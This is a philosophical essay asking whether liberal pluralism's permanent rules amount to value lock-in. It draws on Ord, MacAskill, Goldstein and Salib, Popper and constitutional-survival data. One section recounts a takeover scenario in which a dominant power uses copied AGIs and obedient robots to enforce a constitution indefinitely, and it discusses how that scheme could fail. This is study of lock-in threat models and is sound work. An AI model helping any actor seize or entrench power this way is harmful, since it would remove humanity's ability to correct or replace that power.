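# Does open-ended liberal pluralism lock in its own values?

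## The long reflection, its liberal critics and the charge against them

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea within longtermism, the view that improving the future thousands or even millions of years ahead is a key moral priority. Liberal critics of the long reflection think that rival values should go on coexisting and competing under institutions that can catch and undo mistakes, and that the contest needs no final result. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this position, which can be called open-ended pluralism.

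An obvious reply to the liberal critics is that they would fix humanity's values as surely as any long reflection could, but without reflecting first. A never-ending contest between values needs rules that never let any side win outright, and the rules liberals have in mind come from people who prize free choice, equal standing and open criticism. A community that prizes obedience to scripture would have to compete on terms that its own values condemn.

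### The long reflection and the morally exploratory world

Ord set out the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020) as the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of its destruction is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards begins to realise its potential, for instance by settling other star systems. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post, reproduces the central passages, in which Ord seeks "a final answer" to the question of which future is best for humanity. That would be the true answer if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord allows that even convergence may prove impossible, in which case the task would be to find the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In a note, he considers deals in which different worldviews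 divide up the galaxies.

Nobody has a firm view of how long this would take. Ord guesses centuries or more. According to *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview, and Wei Dai wrote of thousands or millions of years in a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. MacAskill is closer to Ord in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he writes, in a passage Goldstein and Salib quote, that "many centuries" would be worth spending before anyone starts "locking in values or spreading across the stars". Value lock-in means that one set of values controls the future for an extremely long time and is very hard to dislodge.

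*For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay in favour of the long reflection, reports that Ord has since explained that he never meant it as an exact blueprint. It concedes that nobody could halt progress for a thousand years while people think. In the newer version, advanced AI would do much of the thinking, so a few years might be enough for a millennium's worth of reflection.

The case for reflection starts from how badly earlier generations would have chosen. The essay argues that settlers who left for the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, that sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and that today they might take factory farming. Leading moral theories also disagree about whether some worlds are good or bad. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare lies above or below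 some threshold. If the threshold is 1, a world of a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 0.5, is worth plus half a trillion under totalism and minus half a trillion under the critical-level view. A civilisation that filled the galaxy with such minds because it relied on the wrong theory would have made an enormous and perhaps irreversible mistake.

MacAskill's argument relies on how easily moral history could have gone another way. In *Will MacAskill*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about his book, he says that if the Nazis had won the war, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. He concludes that nobody should lock in today's Western values, although he counts abolition, feminism, democracy and liberalism itself as huge gains that humanity might never have made. He thinks good arguments push moral opinion in the right direction, but only weakly.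 The long reflection would give those arguments time to have an effect before anyone does anything drastic.

In the meantime, MacAskill recommends a "morally exploratory world", one that keeps many moral and political options open so that better ideas can win people over. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, identifies the practical elements as free speech, fairly free migration so that people can leave societies they dislike, and charter cities to try out different laws and institutions. The reviewer, who favours limited government and free markets, liked this vision. MacAskill does not insist that people eventually agree. They might develop separate ideas of the good life and trade with one another so that everyone gets most of what they want. A reviewer in the British magazine Prospect interpreted the same proposal as a commitment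 to "meta-values", broad dispositions such as reason, reflection and empathy, which would leave particular questions of political, sexual or religious morality open.

The long reflection is therefore closer to liberalism than the word "critics" suggests, but the two sides disagree about the purpose of exploration. Ord and MacAskill want a society that explores so that it can eventually choose well, and some of the choices they have in mind are permanent, whereas Goldstein and Salib see no need for society to stop choosing.

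### Liberalism with no end-state

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, separate the question of which far-future outcomes would be best from the question of which institutions are most likely to steer towards good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. The first question covers which values should prevail and who should have which resources, and they agree with longtermists that clear answers to it are hard to find. Their answer to the second is to keep markets and democracy permanently. By democracy they mean elections and also structural devices such as the separation of powers. Rights to property, contract, speech and the vote specify how markets and democracy work in detail. Forethought, a research group that interviewed the two on its podcast, reports that they treat as a "null hypothesis" the idea that today's liberal institutions may already provide most of the answers,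 and that it is better to reason at the margin than to design an end-state in detail.

Goldstein and Salib use Marx as a cautionary example. He saw real tendencies in early industrial society, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis that would require a new kind of society. Instead, wages rose and elected governments built welfare states. Nobody at the time could have described how an economy that employed coal miners would come to employ ultrasound technicians in the next century. Goldstein and Salib suspect longtermists of making Marx's mistake when they extrapolate a danger and leave out the institutions that would respond to it.

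They then ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would survive advanced AI, space colonisation and a transformed economy. Some arguments weaken and others grow stronger, which makes the exercise more believable. They concede that there is less reason to rely on the accuracy of large electorates once technology makes individual predictions very good. But democracy's ability to correct errors becomes more important, because a bad ruler who lives for centuries does more damage than one with a normal lifespan. Compromise may also matter more, since enhanced humans and AIs with their own goals could disagree more widely than people do now.

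In one illustration of what they have in mind, humanity has spread through a large part of its light cone, the region of space that it could ever reach. Humans and AIs trade with one another across countless planets, though some planets have little contact with the others. Large regions have agreed on at least enough constitutional ground rules for peaceful relations. A hierarchy of federations sits above the planets, with weaker requirements at the levels that cover more territory. The illustration deliberately leaves out what any of these beings live for.

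Goldstein and Salib care little about reaching a particular destination, as their treatment of viatopia shows. Viatopia is MacAskill's term for an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, which he defines more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20% chance of bringing about such a society, while liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45% of the maximum. If success is worth 50% of the maximum and failure is worth nothing, the coup has an expected value of 0.2 × 50%, or 10% of the maximum. Only the coup offers any chance of viatopia, but Goldstein and Salib would choose the liberal path because its expected value is higher. They would stay liberal even if liberalism achieved only 10% of what is physically possible, provided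 that all other institutions achieved less. They call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because they suspect that carrying it out would mean holding back growth by illiberal means.

The political philosopher Andreas Schmidt reaches a similar position by starting from the value of freedom. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), he defends what he calls long-term liberalism, the view that freedom should be a central goal of institutions, policy and social norms, and that people should often be especially concerned with how their choices can be expected to affect freedom in the long-term future. He understands freedom as having open options. A person is free to do something if she is able to do it, so illness can reduce her freedom, as a censor can. Schmidt compares options to money, an analogy he takes from the philosopher Ian Carter. Just as it makes sense to want money without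 knowing what one will spend it on, it makes sense to want future people to have options without knowing which they will use.

The argument is that liberals should care about the far future, because the reasons for valuing freedom now will also apply to later people, and there may be enormously many of them. Longtermists, in turn, should be liberals because they are so unsure of what will happen and what is right. Schmidt argues that even if fundamentalist Christian theocracy has some small chance of being the best political system, it is a riskier bet than liberal democracy, because many other credible moral views condemn it far more severely. Later generations will probably also know more than this one, which is a reason to keep their options open and avoid locking in contested values that may be mistaken. Free societies allow experiment and argument, so they are likely to leave their descendants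 better equipped to choose.

Schmidt also concludes that people should build and defend liberal values and institutions now, partly because a dictatorship might use AI to make anti-liberal values permanent. He thus treats liberal values as protection against lock-in. A critic who wants to show that liberal openness has a value built into it can easily find one in Schmidt, who gives freedom great weight in justifying institutions. It is harder to find one in Goldstein and Salib, who defend institutions by their results.

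### Value pluralism, reasonable pluralism and liberalism

The word "pluralism" covers several things in this dispute, and some of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Value pluralism is the philosophical thesis that there are many real goods, which cannot all be combined or ranked on one scale. For example, a woman who enters a contemplative order gives up the chance to raise children. Both lives are good, but nobody can lead both fully, and a value pluralist denies that there is any common unit by which one must be better than the other.

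John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the lasting disagreement about the good that free institutions produce among reasonable people. Two nurses, one a devout Catholic and the other secular, might see the same patients, argue in good faith about assisted dying for thirty years, and still disagree. One of them may be wrong, so their disagreement does not show that value pluralism is true.

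Liberalism is a way of arranging politics. In the nurses' country, both nurses may campaign, parliament passes a law on assisted dying, the losing side keeps its jobs and votes, and a later parliament can repeal the law. A hedonist, who believes that pleasure is the only good, can support this arrangement, while a value pluralist can oppose it by arguing that a strict traditional community realises goods that liberal life crowds out.

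Writers do not use these labels consistently. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) remarks that the absence of empire is good for "value pluralism", by which he means the variety of outlooks coexisting in a society. He complains that MacAskill neglects the institutions that sustain this variety, and Goldstein and Salib say something similar about longtermists in general. Their case for democracy appeals to reasonable pluralism and does not depend on value pluralism.

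### The charge in five premises

Schliesser also came near to making the charge itself, though with a different target. In Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, he quotes a passage in which MacAskill contrasts "narrow-minded, parochial, and unreflective" values with "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" ones. MacAskill would most like to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if it is going to happen either way, he wants people to push for the second kind. Schliesser replies that preserving a plurality of values is one thing and accepting deep moral disagreement is another, because the latter means tolerating people who are closed-minded and wary of moral risk. Turned on the liberal critics of the long reflection and set out in full, the objection becomes this argument:

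1. Rival values go on competing only if rules stop any side from ending the competition.
2. The rules can do this indefinitely only if they are very hard to change.
3. The rules express contested liberal values.
4. Holding them fixed excludes communities and futures that reject those values.
5. Fixing contested values indefinitely and excluding the alternatives is value lock-in.

The first premise rests on a familiar danger, that the winner of a competition can end it. A party can win one election and cancel the next, and a church can win over the army and then ban its rivals. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe elections, the separation of powers and individual rights as ways to prevent that kind of dominance.

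The second premise rests on the thought that a rule against ending the competition is of little use if the party that wants to end it can repeal the rule by a simple majority. Goldstein and Salib discuss a version of this problem when they consider giving AIs the vote. An AI costs little to copy, and its maker can shape its preferences, so under a rule of one AI, one vote, whoever bought the most computing power would control the most votes. They suggest remedies including a cap on the AIs' share of the vote and limits on AI reproduction, and they expect that many such rules would have to be entrenched, meaning harder to change than ordinary law.

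Another remedy on the same list, which bears on the third premise, is to require "the installation of basic liberal values" in any new AIs. A defender of open-ended pluralism would normally distinguish first-order values, views about how to live and what is good, from second-order rules about how people with different views may compete, persuade, leave and govern. The third premise is that the second-order rules carry values of their own. A rule that anyone may leave the community she grew up in, for example, gives the individual's choice priority over the community's claim on her.

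The fourth premise covers two kinds of loser. Some are communities, such as a sect that forbids its members to leave and could not go on as it is under the rule just described. Others are whole futures, such as a civilisation of many worlds united by law in a single faith, which could never come about while the rules held. Whether the last premise classifies this result correctly depends on what counts as lock-in.

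Someone who accepts all five steps might draw a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that open-ended pluralism fixes some contested values. Many liberals could accept this. They would have to stop calling their position fully open, but they could still defend the values it fixes. The strong conclusion is that this is as bad as any other lock-in, so a liberal constitution that lasts a million years is no better than a theocracy that lasts as long.

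The five premises do not establish the strong conclusion. They imply that the constitution and the theocracy are both lock-ins, but lock-ins can differ enormously in how much harm they do. To reach the strong conclusion, a critic needs a further premise, such as that only permanence and exclusion make lock-in bad, regardless of what the people living under it remain free to say, try or change. Without such a premise, a critic can still hold the intermediate view that liberal pluralism is a lock-in and does some of the harm lock-ins do, but that every alternative is worse.

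## When a fixed commitment counts as value lock-in

According to the last premise, a society that fixes contested values indefinitely and excludes the alternatives has locked in its values. However, writers on lock-in define it differently, and a lasting liberal order meets some of their definitions more easily than others.

### Definitions

MacAskill's definition in *What We Owe the Future* requires only that a value system, or a set of them, persist for an extremely long time. The EA Forum's short reference entry, *Value lock-in*, is stricter and requires that nobody can change the values any more. A ruling class that could change course at any time but never wants to would meet the first definition but not the second. MacAskill came to see such rulers as a central case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects to defining lock-in as a condition society cannot escape,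 because that leaves out people who could change things but won't.

He prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost every task at least as well as a human. By their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there is real doubt beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less doubt afterwards. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in they might end up with many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will ever adopt values from outside it.

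Locked-in values need not be bad, and nobody has to impose them. Lock-in also becomes a matter of degree, because nobody has specified how far the uncertainty must fall. MacAskill accepts that no clear boundary separates lock-in from other kinds of path dependence, in which events that could easily have gone differently shape what comes later.

Suppose that liberal rules last for a million years while religions, philosophies and ways of life come and go under them. The rules are a locked-in feature of the world. Whether the society has locked in its *values* is harder to say, because its members may live by ideals that nobody today has thought of. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's answer depends on which actors are powerful and what they value. If nobody can stay powerful without accepting liberal rules, the values of the powerful have narrowed in that respect, though they may vary in every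 other. MacAskill's 2025 essay gives the critic some support, because the values whose persistence concerns him include those with "a recipe for how they might reflect and change", and a liberal constitution is arguably such a recipe. The last premise can therefore be true of second-order rules, but the critic has to argue that such rules count as values, because the word "lock-in" doesn't establish that they do.

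### Takeover and convergence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) complains that MacAskill fails to distinguish two very different ways values might stop changing. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, if the universe is stable enough, competition between evolving groups may make the fittest values the most common, without anyone having chosen them.

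Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worked out how a takeover could last, and MacAskill recounts their argument in the Forethought essay. A dominant power writes a constitution of any complexity and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives the AGI control of the police and the army, or builds military and police robots that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the AGIs in service learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

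Hanson doubts that immortality does much to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, yet it still rots. He also argues that immortality does not lead to a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a decentralised world of competing immortals. Even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time, he adds, would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. His point about firms and software is a good argument against inferring stable values from long life alone. It has less force against the scheme with stored copies, which would detect drift by comparing later systems with the original. That scheme could still fail if the AGI started with the wrong goals, or if whoever ran the comparison stopped acting on the result.

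A liberal order could become permanent if AI systems enforced it, or if liberal societies outgrew and outlasted all their rivals. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if central bodies had the power to regulate the competition, so attempts to protect diversity could end up reducing it.

### Five criteria

These disagreements suggest five questions to ask about any fixed commitment:

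1. What does it fix: first-order values or second-order rules?
2. How much of the world does it cover?
3. How long is it likely to last?
4. What would it cost to reverse?
5. What sustains it: force, competition or continuing agreement?

Coverage, duration and difficulty of reversal mostly determine whether a commitment is a lock-in. The other two criteria matter more for judging how objectionable it is. For example, a permanent rule protecting religious choice may have the same duration and coverage as one imposing a religion, but the two leave people with very different choices about how to live.

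One measure of a commitment's durability is its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having been overturned. If the chance of being overturned is the same *p* every year, the probability of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, and for small *p* the half-life is about 0.69/*p*. At a yearly risk of 1%, the half-life is 69 years, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is only about one in 23,000. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. A founder can declare a rule permanent without bringing the risk anywhere near that low.

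The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, but MacAskill thinks that powerful people could make it fall. He imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for ten years, and who use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each term, its risk in the first decade is about 1% a year, the same as for an institution with a half-life of 69 years. But because the terms keep doubling, twenty of them add up to more than ten million years, and the government has a 12% chance of surviving them all. At a constant risk of 1% a year, its chance of lasting that long would be effectively zero.

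MacAskill suggests that the content of a commitment could grow in the same way as its duration. A world might begin by committing only to minimal moral norms and end up with a much more thorough lock-in. A liberal who promises to entrench only second-order rules therefore needs some reason to expect the list of entrenched rules to stay short.

### Four hard cases

The criteria are easiest to judge on cases where intuitions about lock-in pull in different directions.

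| Case | What it fixes | Coverage | Likely duration | Cost of reversal | What sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting ban on slavery | A rule about how people may treat one another | The whole world | Long, if support holds | Repeal is possible but most people would resist it | Agreement, backed by law |
| A state orthodoxy | First-order values | One country | Years to centuries | High for dissenters | Force |
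| A world that freely agrees | First-order values | The whole world | Unknown | Low while people can still change their minds | Agreement |
| A liberal order guarded by AI | Second-order rules | The whole world | Possibly millions of years | Close to prohibitive | Force, perhaps with agreement |

A ban on slavery that was certain to last would be a locked-in feature of the world in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's sense, because it was once uncertain whether slavery would end and there would now be almost no doubt. The ban also rests on a value that slaveholders contested, and it rules out their way of life. Hardly anyone would count this against it. If they are right, value lock-in can be harmless or even welcome, and calling liberalism a lock-in is not in itself a criticism.

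State orthodoxies have often been brutal without lasting long. In one of the historical examples that MacAskill repeats in the Forethought essay, Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Neither ruler came close to locking in her values, even within one country. An orthodoxy can still do permanent damage in a short time. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill also describes how technology could have made Stalin's rule last. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and copy it, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy of him.

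Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would count a world that agreed on its values after free discussion as locked in if people were unlikely enough to change their minds. The stricter EA Forum definition would exclude it, because people could still change their values if they wanted to. A useful test is whether they would respond to a good objection. People persuaded by argument presumably would. MacAskill considers a religious zealot who edits his own mind so that no evidence can ever shake his faith. A world of such zealots might have reached agreement freely, but nobody there could now be argued out of their views. The same goes for a world in which each generation designs its children to share its moral views. Max Planck thought that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing children like this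 could end it without a dictator.

The guarded liberal order is the hardest case for a liberal. A liberal power would build it with the same stored copies and obedient robots as any other power, but would use them to enforce a liberal constitution. MacAskill thinks America's founders may have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the new world order has AGI-enforced institutions based on liberal ideas. Citizens could still argue about God, art and the good life, and change their minds. But unless the constitution included a way to amend its central rules, even a unanimous population could not replace them. This order would count as a lock-in under both the strict and the loose definitions.

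The last premise is therefore true of the guarded order, at least if second-order rules count as values. It is false of a liberal constitution that survives only because each generation keeps supporting it, even if its founders firmly hoped it would last. Goldstein and Salib's slogan, "liberalism forever", could describe either arrangement.

### How long liberal orders have lasted

Written constitutions give one rough measure of durability. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) reports that only half of them last more than nineteen years. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) reports that the yearly risk peaks at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions at age fifteen and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. These figures do not fit together perfectly, since a risk that never rose above 27 per 1,000 would give a half-life of at least 25 years.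 Either way, a constitution runs a risk of a few per cent a year in its early decades, and it is still at risk at fifty.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, treats ambitious executives as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises destabilise them. Good design can lower the risk substantially. The American constitution, in force since 1789, is the oldest, although Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often so that the dead would not rule the living, as Elkins told the Illinois News Bureau.

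Constitutions are a poor measure of liberal order, because France replaced its constitution in 1958 and remained a democracy, and many illiberal states have constitutions. V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg, provides a better measure by asking thousands of country experts to rate political institutions. It classifies a country as a liberal democracy if it has free and fair elections, effective checks on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 45 in 2009. Their share of the world's population fell from 17% in 2005 to 7% in 2025. Our World in Data puts the population of the world's liberal democracies at about 600 million today, half of the 1.2 billion it counted for 2012.

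Much of the latest drop comes from the United States, which lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in over fifty years. Its score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in one year, although its elections held up. The country is close enough to the threshold that measurement error could explain the change in classification. Even so, the world's oldest constitution did not prevent a sharp decline in the liberal institutions it set up.

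The fall from 45 to 31 liberal democracies is a net loss of about 2.3% a year, which would halve their number in about thirty years. Starting the count at the peak exaggerates the long-run trend, and many of the countries that dropped out still hold competitive elections. Decline is also reversible. Of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, ten, including Brazil and Poland, were recovering from an earlier slide towards autocracy, though 44 countries were becoming less democratic.

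A yearly risk of 2% would have to fall by a factor of nearly thirty thousand for liberal institutions to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Nothing in the record suggests that liberalism is close to being locked in today. MacAskill would answer that the past is a poor guide, because earlier rulers died and could not control their successors. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. If AI does remove the old causes of change, liberal institutions, or whatever replaced them, could become permanent for reasons that do not appear in constitutional history.

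### Whether lock-in needs a dominant institution

One of Goldstein and Salib's two replies to people who worry about lock-in is about how likely it is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in without specifying how it might happen, but their argument that it is feasible assumes an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance" and plenty of AGI. Goldstein and Salib point out that no such institution has ever existed. They see liberal institutions as barriers to that kind of dominance, so they conclude that liberal government may be the best protection against lock-in.

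*AGI and Lock-In* includes a scenario in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a dominant institution. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups in a pluralistic society would agree to a permanent consolidation of power when democracy is meant to prevent one. They are also unpersuaded by a deal that would give each group part of what it wanted and have AIs enforce the terms. People can already bind themselves with contracts, laws and elections of various strengths, and Goldstein and Salib do not see why they would want something so much stronger. Schliesser made a related complaint that MacAskill's use of the scenario relies on the great powers choosing world peace.

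The technology does not settle the matter, but lock-in may not need a single dominant institution. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes several ways it could happen without one. A country could use AGI to lock in a constitution within its own borders and then keep its share of global power. Two countries could sign a treaty and align both their armies' AIs with it, which might appeal to them because it would avoid the losses from war. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely without controlling anyone else. The recent decline of liberal democracy also makes it risky to assume that elections and the separation of powers will always work.

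The reply also addresses a different objection. Goldstein and Salib explain how liberal institutions would stop a hostile power from locking in its values, whereas the critic says that the liberal institutions themselves would be locked in. Their argument still helps them here. If power stays so widely spread that nobody can dominate, then nobody can force a breakaway region to remain liberal, and liberal rules will last only where people keep supporting them. Liberalism would not be locked in by force, but it would not be guaranteed to last either. A federation strong enough to bring every region back into line could guarantee it, but would have the dominance that liberal institutions are supposed to prevent.

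### Whether lock-in would matter

The other reply is that value lock-in may matter little to the case for liberalism. Goldstein and Salib do not think that markets and democracy depend much on moral progress to improve social welfare. Markets can move goods to the people who value them most even when everybody is selfish. A future in which values never changed again might therefore still be among the best available, as long as people traded in efficient markets under good democratic government. Here they disagree with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who assumes that good futures need at least some powerful people who are trying to make things good.

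They admit that the reply depends on what welfare is. The economic theorems they rely on measure welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences. If welfare instead consists of pleasure, friendship or art, whether or not anyone wants them, then fixed values could keep an efficient market producing the wrong things indefinitely.

The concession should probably go further, because preferences can be manufactured. MacAskill expects that a future dictator's subjects would endorse the regime because somebody had designed them to. They would get what they wanted, so a theory that measures welfare by satisfied preferences could not easily explain what had gone wrong. Democracy does not remove the problem if whoever creates the citizens can choose what they will want.

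Markets and elections also don't reflect everyone's preferences. If a population's indifference to farm animals could never change, its markets would supply cheap chicken efficiently and its voters would see nothing to correct. The chickens would suffer, and they would presumably prefer not to, so the outcome would be bad even if welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences. Only a change in the population's values would help, which lock-in rules out.

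Goldstein and Salib need to reconcile this reply with the value they place on error correction. They can distinguish bad policies, which voters can notice and reverse, from bad values, which they think matter less. But in the case of the chickens, the policy survives because of the values. Their reply also depends on markets and democracy staying in place while everything else is fixed, which makes the future depend even more on the second-order rules that the critic accuses liberals of locking in.

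## Whether lasting pluralism needs rules that cannot be changed

MacAskill thinks that keeping values open requires fixing some things in place. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he calls this the "lock-in paradox" and says that humanity must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent "a more thorough-going lock-in of values". A Happier World, a video channel that made a series about MacAskill's book, suggests keeping reason, reflection and empathy, and calls this a paradox "we're happy to live with". MacAskill's 2026 essay on viatopia retains the idea. One condition he tentatively lists for viatopia is enough stability that its structures "cannot be easily overturned".

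The critic's first two premises are nearly the same. They are that competition between values needs rules to protect it, and that those rules must be very hard to change. But a rule can be very hard to change without being impossible to change, and the liberal's best answers to the charge depend on that difference.

### How a contest between values could end

MacAskill worries about what would happen if nobody regulated competition between cultures. A culture can spread by conquest, by attracting immigrants, by coping better with a new environment or by having more children, none of which requires its values to be good. Given enough time, he expects the ideologies that produce the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors to suppress all the others. Even if a tolerant culture led for centuries without silencing anyone, an intolerant one might need to lead only once to silence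 the rest. MacAskill therefore considers remedies such as international laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market.

An essay on the blog No Set Gauge makes a similar argument about freedom in general. If some ways of behaving are better than others at gaining power, people who behave that way will end up with a disproportionate share of the future. They may then be strong enough to violate everyone else's rights, so a society that permits everything may not stay free.

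According to A Happier World, many schools of thought competed in China during the Warring States era. Confucians taught respect for parents and rulers, Mohists taught equal concern for everyone, and Legalists wanted heavy punishments and a powerful army. In 221 BC the state of Qin, under Legalist influence, conquered the rest of China and took strong measures against the other schools. This is the kind of outcome MacAskill fears, but the Qin dynasty fell fifteen years later, and Confucianism became the favoured doctrine of China's dynasties until 1912. The case is good evidence that an open contest between values can end, but weaker evidence that military strength decides which values last, because the doctrine behind the conquest soon lost its dominance.

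### Popper's paradoxes

The philosopher Karl Popper, who left Austria in 1937, discussed the same danger in the notes to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* reproduces part of the note, which begins with the paradox of freedom. If nothing restrains anybody, the bully is free to enslave the meek, so unlimited freedom leads to very great restraint. Similarly, the paradox of tolerance is that if a society tolerates even the intolerant and is not prepared to defend itself against them, they will destroy both the tolerant and tolerance. China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* also describes a "paradox of democracy", that a democracy can vote itself out of existence. Popper had seen the German parliament vote to hand its power to Hitler's cabinet.

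Popper's remedy was milder than people often suppose. He thought it "most unwise" to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed the right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their leaders might forbid followers to listen to argument and teach them to reply with "their fists or pistols". He also wanted to make incitement to intolerance and persecution a crime, like incitement to murder.

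In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, an essay in Persuasion, the political scientist Yascha Mounk reads the note as justifying suppression only as a last resort. He argues that the state must enforce its laws against people who use violence against the social order or minorities, but should let people who merely hold hostile views speak freely. He points out that fifty years ago a large majority of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage deeply immoral, and that large majorities now support same-sex marriage and see nothing wrong with interracial marriage. This change happened in a country with unusually few limits on speech.

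That history counts strongly against the idea that intolerant views win whenever people are free to express them. It offers less evidence about an organised movement on the verge of taking power, the case that worried Popper most. Mounk's interpretation also simplifies the note, where Popper writes that any movement preaching intolerance "places itself outside the law", whether or not it preaches violence.

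Popper supports the critic's first premise only with qualifications. He thinks argument and public opinion protect the contest most of the time, and coercive rules matter when those fail. He doesn't support the second premise, because a right to suppress in an emergency need not be an unchangeable rule. But somebody has to decide when there is an emergency, and Mounk warns that the people who make such decisions are almost by definition the powerful, who easily persuade themselves that they are defending freedom.

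### Defending liberal principles against fanatics

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* applies Popper's problem to a future with advanced AI. It defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The report counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. It argues that fanatics would still want to lock in their values after reflecting on them, so giving them more time to think may not help. It also cites surveys in which over half of respondents in Iran and over 90% in Pakistan said that theirs was the only acceptable religion. Many people who say this would never harm anyone, so the figures are a much better measure of exclusive belief than of fanaticism.

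The report's remedy is to defend classical liberal principles such as open debate, toleration, equality before the law and the separation of powers. These principles let people who disagree about ultimate truths live together by agreeing on procedures, but they depend on citizens who believe in them as well as on institutions. For a civilisation spread across galaxies, the report suggests a founding constitution, whose most important provision might be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. A note adds that the same principle should probably also protect fanatics from what they find intolerable, such as the gratuitous burning of holy books, unless there are very strong reasons to allow it. A liberal could support entrenching the ban on torture and still object to the limit on expression, so even a constitution designed around one minimal rule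 may soon acquire others that liberals dispute.

Commenters challenged the report's confidence in liberalism. One pointed to the anti-communist massacres in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from the United States. A co-author replied that such crimes violate liberal principles, and another reader answered that Marxists make the same excuse for communist regimes. The co-author argued that the two cases differ in design, because Leninist parties concentrate power on purpose, whereas the CIA had to hide its operations from Congress and the American government eventually declassified the documents.

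This is a reasonable argument that liberal systems have better safeguards, but it does not show that making those safeguards harder to change would have saved anyone in Indonesia. American officials did not need to amend the Constitution, because they could act in secret and far from the people it protected.

Readers also noted that the Nazis rose to power in a fairly liberal society, partly by exploiting free speech. The co-author blamed economic disaster, the Treaty of Versailles and weaknesses in the German constitution, and compared liberalism to seat belts, which people still wear although some die wearing them. Another commenter asked who would decide which ideologies count as fanatical, and preferred to make all rulers accountable to the people their decisions affect. Liberals have good reason to agree, because a rule that every government must face an election restrains fanatics without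 anyone having to identify them.

### Rules for changing the rules

Constitutional law has a similar problem. A constitution that allows amendments must contain a rule for making them. If people can use that rule to change the rule itself, a large enough majority can lawfully abolish elections and then ban further amendments, leaving no lawful way to change the constitution. If they cannot, at least one rule is fixed.

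The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross presented this as a logical puzzle in 1969. Suppose only a referendum can change a constitution, and a referendum replaces this rule with one that lets parliament make changes alone. The new rule gets its authority from the old one but contradicts it. To solve this, Ross assumed a deeper norm that nobody can amend. It requires people to obey the authority named in the constitution until that authority appoints a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. The American philosopher Peter Suber replied in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that legal systems can change their own amendment rules because officials and citizens accept the result, even if it is hard to reconcile with formal logic.

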